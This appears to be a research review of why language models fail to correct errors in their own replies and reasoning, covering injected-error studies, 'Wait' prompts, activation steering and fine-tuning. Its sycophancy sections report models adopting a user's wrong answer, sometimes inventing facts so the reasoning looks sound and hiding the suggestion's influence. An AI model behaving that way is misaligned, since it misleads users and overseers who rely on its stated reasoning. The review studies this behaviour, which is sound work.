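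However, these rates are weak evidence about self-correction. Two worked examples at the start included the instruction to answer only from the text, so a model that replied "Sydney" was following instructions. Replies were also limited to 12 tokens, and the false statement was in the supplied text, not the model's own answer. The experiment shows that knowing a fact does not by itself stop a model from repeating a false version of it. It cannot show what a model would do after writing the falsehood in its own answer, with enough tokens left to correct it.

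The evidence on world facts is therefore thin. Sadi and colleagues suggest repeating their replacement experiment using only questions that each model answers correctly in isolation. For now, the nearest substitute is Tsui's set of trivial questions, which also have short answers that the models know. Correction rates on those questions ranged from 0.4 to 97.6 per cent, so it is hard to predict what a particular model will do after "The capital of Australia is Sydney" without testing it.

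## What happens when the error sits inside a chain of reasoning?

A model that reasons before it answers can still recover from a wrong step, because it has more steps to write. Recovery rates vary widely between studies. In one study, a model reached the right answer about 96 per cent of the time after testers altered a step. In another, which used the same set of school word problems, a larger model from the same family did so 12 per cent of the time. Much of that gap probably comes from how the testers altered the text.

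Researchers call a model's written reasoning a chain of thought, and they test it by altering one step and having the model continue from there. In an early use of this method, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues added mistakes to find out whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes down. If researchers add a mistake to a step and the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need that step.

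Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, so she earns $460 for 45 hours. The altered solution gave the overtime rate as 1.5 times the normal rate, or $15 an hour. Continuing from there, Llama 3.3 70B openly corrected the error by writing that the problem gives 1.2 and recalculating the rate as $12. If the model had used the $15, the error would have propagated to a final answer of $475. If it had written that five hours at $12 make $60, without mentioning the $15, that would have been a silent bypass.

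### How often does a wrong step spread?

Jia and Mu measured these three outcomes in three small models, using word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). They altered each solution a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. In the word problems, they changed a number or an operator. In the other two sets, they inserted a false claim, for example one that ruled out the correct option.

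The table gives the share of continuations in which the error propagated. The figures in brackets are the models' ordinary accuracy on the same benchmark.

| Model | Word problems | Exam questions | Harder reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

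Gemma and Llama followed the error more often on benchmarks where they were less accurate. The same pattern appears across subjects within the exam questions, which all have four options and received the same kinds of false claim. Gemma followed the error in 7.5 per cent of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7 per cent in global facts. Jia and Mu conclude that models rely on the written reasoning most when a task is hard, and can largely do without it when the task is easy.

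Lucky guesses probably account for part of this pattern, because a model can pass Jia and Mu's baseline by guessing correctly among four options. If Llama guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, an accuracy of 40.8 per cent would mean that it knew about 21 per cent of the answers and guessed another 20 per cent correctly. Lucky guesses would then make up nearly half of its retained questions, and it could easily get those wrong on a second attempt, even without a planted error. The same calculation gives about one in nine for Gemma.

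The figures for the harder reasoning tasks are also too high, because an automatic rule sometimes failed to match answers given as words or option letters and counted correct ones as wrong. In a random sample, two human readers found that the error had propagated in 24 per cent of Gemma's cases on these tasks, compared with 44 per cent according to the published labels. They found 15 per cent on the exam questions and none on the word problems, so the three types of task stay in the same order, with smaller differences between them.

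The DeepSeek model, which was trained on the output of the reasoning model R1, does not fit the pattern. It had the lowest accuracy on two of the three benchmarks but seldom followed the error on any of them. Jia and Mu attribute this to checking behavior it acquired in training. But they altered the solution the model writes after its separate thinking stage, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a mistake in the thinking. They also kept only its longer solutions, which makes its rates hard to compare with the other models' rates.

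### A right answer need not mean the model noticed

On the word problems, the judge labelled 94.5 per cent of Gemma's continuations as silent bypass, where the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the error, and only 1.6 per cent as open correction.

A model can reach the right answer despite an altered step because the question is still in its input. If the altered step gives a wrong overtime rate, the model can take the right one from the question and carry on. Some alterations also do little damage. Changing "5 × 12 = 60" to "5 ÷ 12 = 60" makes the line false but leaves the correct result, 60, for the next step to use. On a multiple-choice question, the model may also pick the right option by chance.

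The published labels probably overstate how often models openly corrected themselves. Most disagreements between the human readers and the judge were over texts that the judge labeled self-correction and both readers considered silent bypass. A high correction rate in a reasoning test therefore shows that the model often reached the correct answer despite the error. A tester needs separate evidence, either from the text or from the model's internal activations, to claim that the model detected the error.

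### Ordinary models recover, at a cost

Silver and colleagues tested whether a model needs special training in reasoning to recover from an error. They had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then introduced a mistake, such as a shifted decimal point or "60% more than $5" in place of "60% of $5", and each model finished its own altered solution. The table shows accuracy with and without the mistake on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

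| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

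Only QwQ and R1 are reasoning models. On MATH-500, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B came within ten percentage points of QwQ. When all the models continued from the same openings, written by another model, these two non-reasoning models scored 51.8 and 53.8 per cent and QwQ scored 50.8. Silver and colleagues take this as evidence that strong models can already correct themselves and that reasoning training strengthens this ability.

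The comparison somewhat favors the ordinary models. QwQ did worse on openings in an unfamiliar style, apparently because they did not trigger its usual self-questioning. On the word problems, where it continued from its own openings, it beat both ordinary models by more than 20 points. R1 lost only about two points on MATH-500, whoever wrote the opening. So the results support a weaker claim, that large models without reasoning training recover fairly often, and they don't rule out a substantial benefit from such training.

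### Wrong openings and wrong drafts

A reasoning model can also go wrong without a planted mistake. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) introduced the term "prefix dominance trap" for the difficulty of recovering from a poor start. For each model, the researchers chose ten problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They took one failed solution to each problem, kept the first 15 per cent, and had the model continue it 16 times. They then compared the accuracy of these continuations with that of attempts that started from scratch.

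The reported drop of nearly 20 per cent is in percentage points, and was 19.88 for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. With only ten openings per model, one or two unusual ones could shift the result noticeably. The models were also already unreliable on these problems, so an opening could affect the result more than it could on a problem the model always solves.

These openings are the model's own text, so they aren't artificial in the way injected errors are. But an opening from a failed solution may contain no false statement, only the start of an unpromising method. The model then has no error to correct and needs to change its approach. Letting parallel attempts exchange short summaries of their progress helped with this, narrowing the 14-billion-parameter model's gap to 7.81 points.

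Misleading text also lowers accuracy when it is in the prompt rather than the model's reply. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put one or two failed solutions in the prompt, told the model to check them, and asked for a new solution. They tested 11 reasoning models on up to eight tasks, using problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9 to 17.5 per cent on AIME 2024 when given one failed solution. The strongest models lost much less. GPT-5 fell from 88.8 to 88.1 per cent on the same problems, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not change.

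The model starts a new reply here, so this is not a forced-prefix test. It complements Tsui's comparison, where the user-stated condition also gave the model a fresh turn. Evidently, a wrong solution that a model has just read can still mislead it in a fresh turn.

Recognising the error did not always help. Cheng and colleagues picked out the replies in which a model had explicitly judged the draft incorrect. In those replies, GPT-OSS-20B scored only 28.5 per cent on the AIME 2024 problems, and its accuracy on these and three other sets of competition problems was lower than without a draft. But Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered much of their no-draft accuracy and sometimes exceeded it. The selected replies don't cover the same mix of problems as the full test, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

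Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks. Results from a puzzle called the Game of 24 suggest why. The player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24, and any attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. The models' new attempts were closer to the wrong draft than attempts made without it were, so the models were reusing parts of its structure even while looking for a different answer.

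### What explains the difference between the studies?

The optimistic and pessimistic findings conflict less than they seem to, because Silver and colleagues emphasise the problems that the models still solved, while *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* emphasises the ones they got wrong. On MATH-500, the planted mistake lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, 24 for QwQ and 31 for Qwen 2.5 72B. These drops are at least as large as the one reported as the prefix dominance trap.

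The results on school word problems are much harder to reconcile. Gemma-2-9B reached the right answer in about 96 per cent of Jia and Mu's continuations, whereas the larger Gemma 2 27B did so in only 12.1 per cent of cases in Silver and colleagues' test. Jia and Mu used only problems that the model had already solved, but Gemma 2 27B normally solves 90.8 per cent of the problems, so this selection explains little of the difference.

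Difficulty can't explain the gap, because both studies used GSM8K. Silver and colleagues also found better recovery on harder problems. With the mistake in place, Gemma 2 27B kept 13 per cent of its normal accuracy on GSM8K and 44 per cent on the harder MATH-500. Perhaps more of the mistakes in MATH-500 had no effect on the final answer, but the study did not check this.

Errors that come later in the reasoning propagate less often, but they still propagate. In Jia and Mu's tests, errors propagated in 33.5 per cent of cases when they came a quarter of the way through, 27.4 per cent at the halfway point and 22.5 per cent at three quarters. An early mistake leaves more steps that can depend on it. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) found that accuracy fell as the misleading prefix grew longer, which is compatible with Jia and Mu's result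 because the prefixes differ. In Jia and Mu's design, everything before the altered step is correct, so a later cut gives the model more sound working to build on, while a longer piece of a failed solution gives it more bad working.

The most likely explanation is how well the planted error fits the text around it. In the overtime example, the altered solution changed both the multiplier, to 1.5, and the resulting rate, to $15, so the model could find the error only by going back to the question. Jia and Mu changed one number or operator in a single step, which can leave a visible contradiction or even the correct result. They say that consistent changes across several steps might propagate more. Correction rates were also low on Tsui's word problems, where the planted mistake carried through to the final answer.

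Jia and Mu's statistics are weaker evidence against this explanation than they seem. They attribute 98.8 per cent of the variation their model explains to task difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the type of error, but these are shares of the explained variation only, and none of their error types involved rewriting several steps consistently. Even among the types they tried, the choice could still matter a great deal. On multi-step arithmetic, changed numbers propagated in 64.5 per cent of cases and false claims in 18.6 per cent. The size of the numerical change made almost no difference. Adding one to a number misled Gemma about as often as more than doubling it.

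Researchers could easily test this directly by altering the same step of the same solutions in two ways, once leaving the later numbers alone and once recalculating them, and running both versions on one model. Until someone does this, the explanation remains only plausible, because the studies it draws on differ in several other ways.

### Reasoning that drifts towards the user's answer

A model can also go wrong partway through its reasoning because the user has suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko looked for the sentences where this happens and called them sycophantic anchors. The questions came from school science exams. In each conversation, the user first talked about their uncertainty or something personal, then asked the question and suggested a wrong option.

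To find an anchor, Duszenko cut the model's reasoning after each sentence in turn and generated 20 new continuations from every cut. If $\text{acc}(s_{1:k})$ is the share of correct answers when the model continues after sentence $k$, the importance of that sentence is:

$$\text{Imp}(s_k) = \text{acc}(s_{1:k-1}) - \text{acc}(s_{1:k})$$

Suppose 16 of 20 continuations are correct when the model starts just before a sentence, and 5 of 20 when it starts just after. The sentence's importance score is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, which measures its effect relative to whatever the model would have written in its place. Duszenko counts a sentence as a sycophantic anchor if its score is at least 0.5. The text before each cut is in effect a forced prefix, but the model wrote it, so the errors in it are natural ones.

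With 20 continuations, if the true accuracy were 50 per cent both before and after a sentence, chance would typically produce a measured difference of around 0.16 in either direction. A threshold of 0.5 is well above that, but Duszenko also tried a threshold of 0.1, which is below it.

In one 8-billion-parameter model, anchors were most common 5 to 15 per cent of the way through the reasoning. About 41 per cent of anchors gave a plausible but false justification, and 22 per cent treated the user's suggestion as something the answer had to fit. The word "user" was ten times as common in anchors as in sentences that steered the model towards the right answer.

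The number of anchors is puzzling, though. The importance scores in a reply add up to the accuracy at the start minus the accuracy at the end, which can't exceed 1, so a reply can contain more than two anchors only if the accuracy rises again between them. Duszenko reports 1,462 anchors in 509 replies of about 20 sentences each, and says that 87 per cent of the sycophantic replies and 13 per cent of the correct ones contained a strong anchor. That is roughly ten for each reply that had any. Either the model changed direction repeatedly, or the anchors were counted by a different rule from the formula. It therefore seems unsafe to conclude that a single sentence usually changes the answer.

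The probability ratio shows which answer the model would favour if it had to answer immediately, whereas resampling shows where the reasoning tends to end up. In the conversation about the tsunami, the model favoured the correct option until the fifth of 11 sentences, which shifted the odds towards the user's answer by a factor of about 2,400. Changes can be this abrupt, although this one came later in the reasoning than most anchors do.

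Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it. The evidence for the build-up comes from simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 68 per cent at the end of the prompt to 73 to 78 per cent at the anchor, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The higher of the end-of-prompt figures suggest that, in some models, the conversation had influenced the outcome before the reasoning began.

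### Does reasoning reduce deference or disguise it?

Reasoning usually makes a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, but when the model does adopt it, the reasoning can make the answer look better supported than it is. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with and without written reasoning. The wrong suggestion came from the user in some prompts and was attributed to a Stanford professor in others. The table shows the share of factual and mathematical questions on which a model switched to the suggested wrong answer after answering correctly without a suggestion.

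| Model | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

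Reasoning lowered the rate of switching to the user's answer in five of the six models, in Qwen's case by more than three quarters. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate doubled. The figures for o3-mini are harder to interpret because it is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying even when the prompt asks for a direct answer. All six models are now old, so the table is better evidence that reasoning can raise or lower the rate than a guide to current systems.

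When the models reasoned but still gave in to the suggestion, the most common pattern on factual and mathematical questions was reasoning that supported one answer, or none, followed by an abrupt switch to the suggested one. A careful reader could catch this inconsistency. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer, which is harder to spot because the argument appears consistent. Feng and colleagues found that a suggestion in the prompt had little effect on the length, sentence structure or emotional tone of the reasoning, so these features do little to help readers detect its influence.

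The reasoning is no more revealing when it helps a model avoid the mistake. In most cases where a model accepted an incorrect suggestion when answering directly but resisted it when reasoning, it neither mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning nor spent extra effort on the suggested option. As with a silent bypass, the answer was correct, but the text didn't show whether the model had rejected the mistake or solved the problem without it.

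## Why do models go on with an error, and what makes them turn back?

A model that corrects 1 + 1 = 3 when a user writes it, but leaves the same mistake in its own reply, can do the sum. There are three main explanations for why it doesn't correct itself, and each suggests a different way to make it do so.

One explanation for why models go on with an error is that published text seldom contradicts itself halfway through. Writers usually fix their mistakes before anyone reads them, so in training text a claim is followed more often by supporting detail than by a retraction. A model that has learned this pattern would continue "The capital of Australia is Sydney" with more about Sydney.

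Another reason models go on with an error lies in the example conversations, called instruction data, that developers use to turn a raw model into a chatbot. Most of the replies in them are polished, so the model is trained on few that make a mistake and then correct it.

The chat format may matter too. In training conversations, a user's message sometimes contains a mistake for the assistant to fix, while the assistant's own text is nearly always right. A model could learn from this to check what the user wrote and build on what it wrote itself.

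| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text seldom retracts a claim | A word that often comes before a retraction will produce corrections, even in a model with no chat training | Adding "Wait" after the error |
| Instruction data contains polished replies | Training on replies with corrections in them will raise the correction rate, even on other subjects | Fine-tuning; reasoning models |
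| The model handles its own messages differently | Changing how the model represents the role will raise the correction rate while the text stays the same | Steering |

All three could be true at once. A model may learn from polished replies to handle its own messages differently, as Tsui believes.

### What the training data contains

Tsui counted how often seven correction markers ("Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm") appear in public training datasets. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median was zero and at least 95 per cent of examples had no more than one. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 (Mixture-of-Thoughts) and 170 (OpenThoughts3). On the word problems, the tested models' replies contained 179.5 per cent more markers when the user stated the error than when it was in the model's own reply. On the harder mathematics,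 they contained 73.6 per cent more.

The gap between the datasets is partly due to length, because the counts are per example and reasoning traces are far longer than ordinary replies. Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because even if a trace were 50 times as long as an ordinary reply, 170 markers would be more than three for each reply's worth of text, and ordinary replies usually have none. Some markers also don't signal corrections, since "But" can introduce any contrast.

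A bigger weakness is that these counts come from other datasets, because most of the tested models' developers have not released their instruction data. The counts also can't explain why some models correct nearly all the trivial errors in their own replies and others correct almost none.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a closer link by tracking the word "wait" through the training of OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage. After training on general text, the model wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens when solving mathematics problems. After the next stage, whose data included reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03. Across other model families, 13 of 14 models that learned from reasoning traces began using the word when their base model had not used it.

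Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right final answers, was rarely enough to make a model write "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs that applied it directly to base models that did not already use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. This supports the view that the word comes from training data, but it also means that a model can become much better at mathematics without it. Counting "wait" is therefore a poor way to measure how well a model corrects itself.

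### Adding "Wait" after the error

If a model can correct an error but doesn't start to, starting the correction for it might be enough. Tsui tested this by adding one word right after the wrong answer in the model's reply, with no extra training. The table shows average correction rates for the 14 open models.

| Condition | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-reply error, nothing added | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
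| "However" added | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| "But" added | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| "Wait" added | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Same error stated by the user | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the self-correction blind spot by an average of 89.3 per cent, which would lower the overall figure from 64.5 per cent to about 7 per cent. On the trivial questions, models did slightly better with "Wait" than when the user stated the error.

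The explanation based on ordinary text predicts that this should work before any chat training, and some evidence supports that prediction. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested 40 partly trained checkpoints of OLMo-2, an earlier open model, on six kinds of task. The checkpoints had seen no instruction data. Each received a chain of thought that led to a wrong answer, followed by a trigger such as "Wait,". The checkpoints corrected at least one error in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and task when another model had written the faulty reasoning, and in 154 when the reasoning was their own.

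One success per combination is an easy standard to meet, especially as some sets contained thousands of questions. The lower figure for the models' own reasoning doesn't show that they treat it differently, because those sets included only questions that every checkpoint of that size had got wrong. The rise in accuracy with more training is more informative, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of the computation used. The ability to recover from faulty reasoning evidently begins to develop before chat training, so instruction data can't be its only source.

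### Does "Wait" simply invite a different answer?

When a tester adds "Wait" after a model's answer, the word is itself a forced prefix. People who write "Wait" after an answer are usually about to question it, so the word alone might lead a model to change its answer, even if it hasn't detected an error. To rule this out, a tester would have to add "Wait" after correct answers too and count how many the model abandons.

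Tsui did not run this control. Every item in the benchmark starts from a wrong answer, so a change can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. This matters most on the trivial set, where 142 of the 286 questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and the planted answer is the wrong one. A model that always switched to the other number after "Wait" would get all 142 right without comparing anything. The objection is much weaker for the word problems, where a random new number would almost never be correct, so the models must have solved many of them to get from 18.3 to 79.6 per cent.

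Kou and colleagues added "Wait," after correct steps and used the neutral word "Next," as a comparison. A judge model classified the base version of OLMo-3 as revising the correct step in 11.7 per cent of cases after "Wait," and 5.0 per cent after "Next,". After reinforcement learning, the figures were 20.8 and 5.5 per cent. "Hold on," had about the same effect as "Wait,".

The judge was unreliable. In a sample of 40 continuations, it identified only 26.8 per cent of the revisions that human readers found, and a second judge found a much smaller effect. An automatic check for changed numbers found no difference between the two words, but another model confirmed only 5 of 50 flagged changes. Kou and colleagues therefore call the test inconclusive. Even a reliable result would not show whether the revisions corrected errors, because a model can revise a correct step and still finish with the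 right answer.

When models write "wait" unprompted, it is some evidence of an error. In a separate test, Kou and colleagues gave the same model pairs of partial solutions, identical except that one contained an arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the final model wrote it in 73.7 per cent of the continuations that followed an error and 25.4 per cent of those that did not. The base model wrote it in 47.1 and 19.9 per cent. Where errors are rare, many "waits" would still be false alarms. If one step in ten were wrong, only about a quarter of the final model's "waits" would follow a wrong step.

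Many of these false alarms are probably harmless. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the correct answer through a solution and separates uses of "wait" that come before this probability jumps from those that come after. A "wait" before the jump tends to open a new line of reasoning, while one after it usually introduces a double-check of an answer the model has already reached.

Sometimes, though, re-checking turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) found that this happened in 8.10 per cent of failed solutions by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. Training designed to discourage needless checking lowered the rate to 2.65 per cent. These were the model's own re-checks, and a forced "Wait" could have this effect more or less often.

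Budget forcing comes closer to a forced test because it inserts "Wait" whenever a reasoning model is about to stop, whether its answer is right or wrong. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which small models that were fine-tuned and then forced to continue sometimes did worse than their base models. Some of that loss may have come from the fine-tuning rather than the added "Wait".

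The missing control matters for anyone who wants to use "Wait" in practice. On the word problems, adding the word corrected about 61 more errors in every 100. If 5 per cent of a model's replies were wrong, adding "Wait" to every reply would fix about 3 replies in 100, but the gain would disappear if the word also spoiled more than 3.2 per cent of the correct ones. Nobody has measured how often "Wait" spoils correct replies on Tsui's benchmark.

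### Steering along the conversational-role direction

Adding a word changes both the text and the model's state. To test the role explanation separately, Tsui kept the text the same and changed the activations, the numbers a model computes at each token. The experiments used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The method begins by running each problem twice, once with the error in the model's reply and once with it in the user's message. Both runs contain the same error, so its last token is the same in each. At that token, Tsui records the vector of activations $h$ that passes from one layer to the next, subtracts the user version from the own-reply version and averages the result over all $N$ problems:

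$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{own}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{user}}\right)$$

Differences specific to one problem should largely cancel out, leaving the conversational-role direction, $d$, which captures how the model's state differs when it is reading its own message. From the middle layers onward, directions computed from different question sets were more similar than expected by chance, so $d$ does not depend on one kind of problem.

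Next comes the steering. The model reads an error in its own reply, and at the last token of the error, in layer 13, Tsui replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A negative $\alpha$ subtracts the direction, which makes the model's state more like the one it has when a user states the error. At $\alpha = -1$, the shift equals the average difference between the two conditions. The model then continues normally.

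One control reverses the direction, which should make corrections rarer. The other uses a random vector of the same length, to check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The direction in the table came from the word problems only, and "strength 3" means $\alpha = -3$ for the role direction.

| Model and question set | No steering | Role direction, strength 3 | Role direction, strength 5 | Random vector, strength 3 | Reversed direction, strength 3 | Error stated by user |
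|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, word problems | 1.9% | 25.8% | 31.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 65.2% |
| Llama, trivial questions | 13.6% | 48.6% | 27.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama, harder mathematics | 2.0% | 13.4% | 12.3% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 18.1% |
| Qwen, word problems | 19.0% | 31.4% | 60.8% | 19.1% | 16.3% | 89.5% |
| Qwen, trivial questions | 55.9% | 63.3% | 66.4% | 59.8% | 64.3% | 68.2% |
| Qwen, harder mathematics | 14.1% | 20.5% | 26.6% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 57.6% |

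On the word problems at strength 3, the controls gave the expected results, and steering along the role direction raised the correction rate clearly in Llama and modestly in Qwen. This is good evidence that the model's representation of role affects whether it corrects an error. The effect was partial, however, as steering closed about 38 per cent of the gap between own-reply and user-stated errors for Llama and 18 per cent for Qwen.

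The results on the trivial questions are less clear. For Qwen, the reversed direction did as well as the real one, probably because the gap was already small. For Llama, the random vector lowered the rate from 13.6 per cent to zero, so disturbing the model at this point does harm by itself. The role direction raised the rate 48.6 points above the result with the random vector, but only 35 points above that of the unmodified model.

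Steering can be too strong. At strength 5, Llama's correction rate on the trivial questions fell back to 27.3 per cent, and the model occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant's message before correcting the error, as if a user had just finished speaking.

That detail suggests that the direction represents more than authorship. When an error ends a user's message, the assistant starts a new reply next. A model pushed towards that state may therefore be preparing to start a new reply. The same confound affects the comparison between errors in the model's own reply and errors stated by the user.

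### Why "Wait" seems to work by another route

If "Wait" worked by making a model treat its own text as a user's, the word should shift the activations along the same direction. Tsui measured the change that adding "Wait" produces at layer 13 and calculated how much of it lies along $d$. The result can be stated as an equivalent steering strength. If the change is $\Delta h$, the usual calculation is

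$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\Delta h \cdot d}{d \cdot d}$$

The average shift along this direction was −0.09 for Llama and −0.01 for Qwen. Steering Llama at −1, more than ten times as strong, had raised its correction rate on the word problems only from 1.9 to 3.4 per cent, so a shift of −0.09 can't account for the effect of "Wait". On the harder mathematics, "Wait" raised Llama's correction rate from 2.0 to 19.4 per cent and Qwen's from 14.1 to 44.2 per cent, more than steering achieved at any strength.

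A simpler explanation fits these numbers. Steering changes the model's state while it reads the error, but the reply can still end there. After "Wait", the reply is unlikely to end, and rechecking the answer is one of the likely continuations. The model may have learned this link from ordinary text, as Tsui suggests, and the OLMo-2 results are consistent with that. However, the measurement covers only one layer of two small models, and the effects of steering and "Wait" could still converge in a later layer.

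### Training on corrections

If models go on with an error because they were trained on polished replies, training them on replies that contain corrections should change their habits. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two passes through 5,306 short reasoning traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts. The blind spot shrank by 76.0 per cent on average.

| Question set | Own-reply errors corrected, before → after | User-stated errors corrected, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
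|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% | 0.829 → 0.088 |
| GSM8K-SC | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% | 0.971 → 0.347 |
| PRM800K-SC | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% | 0.889 → 0.212 |

Part of this improvement appears only because the model became worse at correcting the user on two of the three sets. If those rates had not changed, the blind spot would have been about 0.22 instead of 0.09 on the trivial questions and 0.44 instead of 0.35 on the word problems. The model still corrected its own replies much more often.

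More than 98 per cent of the traces came from non-mathematical sources, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it probably did not learn the relevant mathematics from them. It may have learned to go back over an answer, or simply to keep writing after one, which would help on questions where it used to stop. Tsui reports that the corrections in the traces account for a large share of the improvement, but the comparison data also contained a form of correction, in solutions that ruled out wrong options one by one.

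Reasoning models get much more of this training. DeepSeek trained two versions of Llama on 600,000 reasoning traces, and their blind spots were 84.1 per cent smaller on average than those of the ordinary Llama models. The larger version corrected its own errors slightly more often than the user's on both sets of maths problems. The smaller one still had a blind spot of 0.49 on the trivial questions.

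The next table shows how often models corrected errors in their own replies, averaged over the three question sets. The ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3 are the same model with thinking switched off and on, respectively.

| Model | Ordinary version | Ordinary version with "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 and phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
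| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

The Qwen3 rows are the most informative, because both modes use the same weights and therefore have the same stored knowledge. They also complicate the training-data explanation, because Qwen3 had been trained on plenty of reasoning and still left most errors uncorrected with thinking switched off. Tsui argues that the chat template signals which mode the model is in, and that the habit of correcting errors is tied to thinking mode.

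Reasoning models use different words to turn back. QwQ-32B began 72.5 per cent of its continuations on the word problems with "Wait,", while R1's most common openings were "No," and "But". On the trivial questions, Qwen3-32B always began with "After". Wording also varies in normal use. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found "wait" in over 95 per cent of the thinking traces of its Qwen models and in 2.7 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

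### Why training on planted errors can fail

If corrections in the training data help, developers could presumably generate them automatically by inserting mistakes into correct solutions and adding the fix. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles.

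Four fifths of their training solutions were correct throughout. In the rest, they inserted one to four errors at random places, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. The models were trained to produce the admission and the correction, but not the wrong step. For comparison, matched models were trained only on correct solutions.

The extra training improved accuracy only a little. It added less than five percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it added about ten points for Qwen and Llama and none for Gemma.

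The models had learned to correct planted errors, but they did much worse on natural ones. Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first mistake and let the trained models continue. One test used planted errors, and the other used errors made by the matched models. On Sudoku, Qwen recognised 94 per cent of the planted errors and 8 per cent of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma's recognition rate fell from 83 per cent for planted errors to 20 per cent for natural ones. Qwen did best on multiplication, where it recognised 100 per cent of the planted errors and 78 per cent of the natural ones, but its correction rate still fell from 99 to 40 per cent. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the wrong step.

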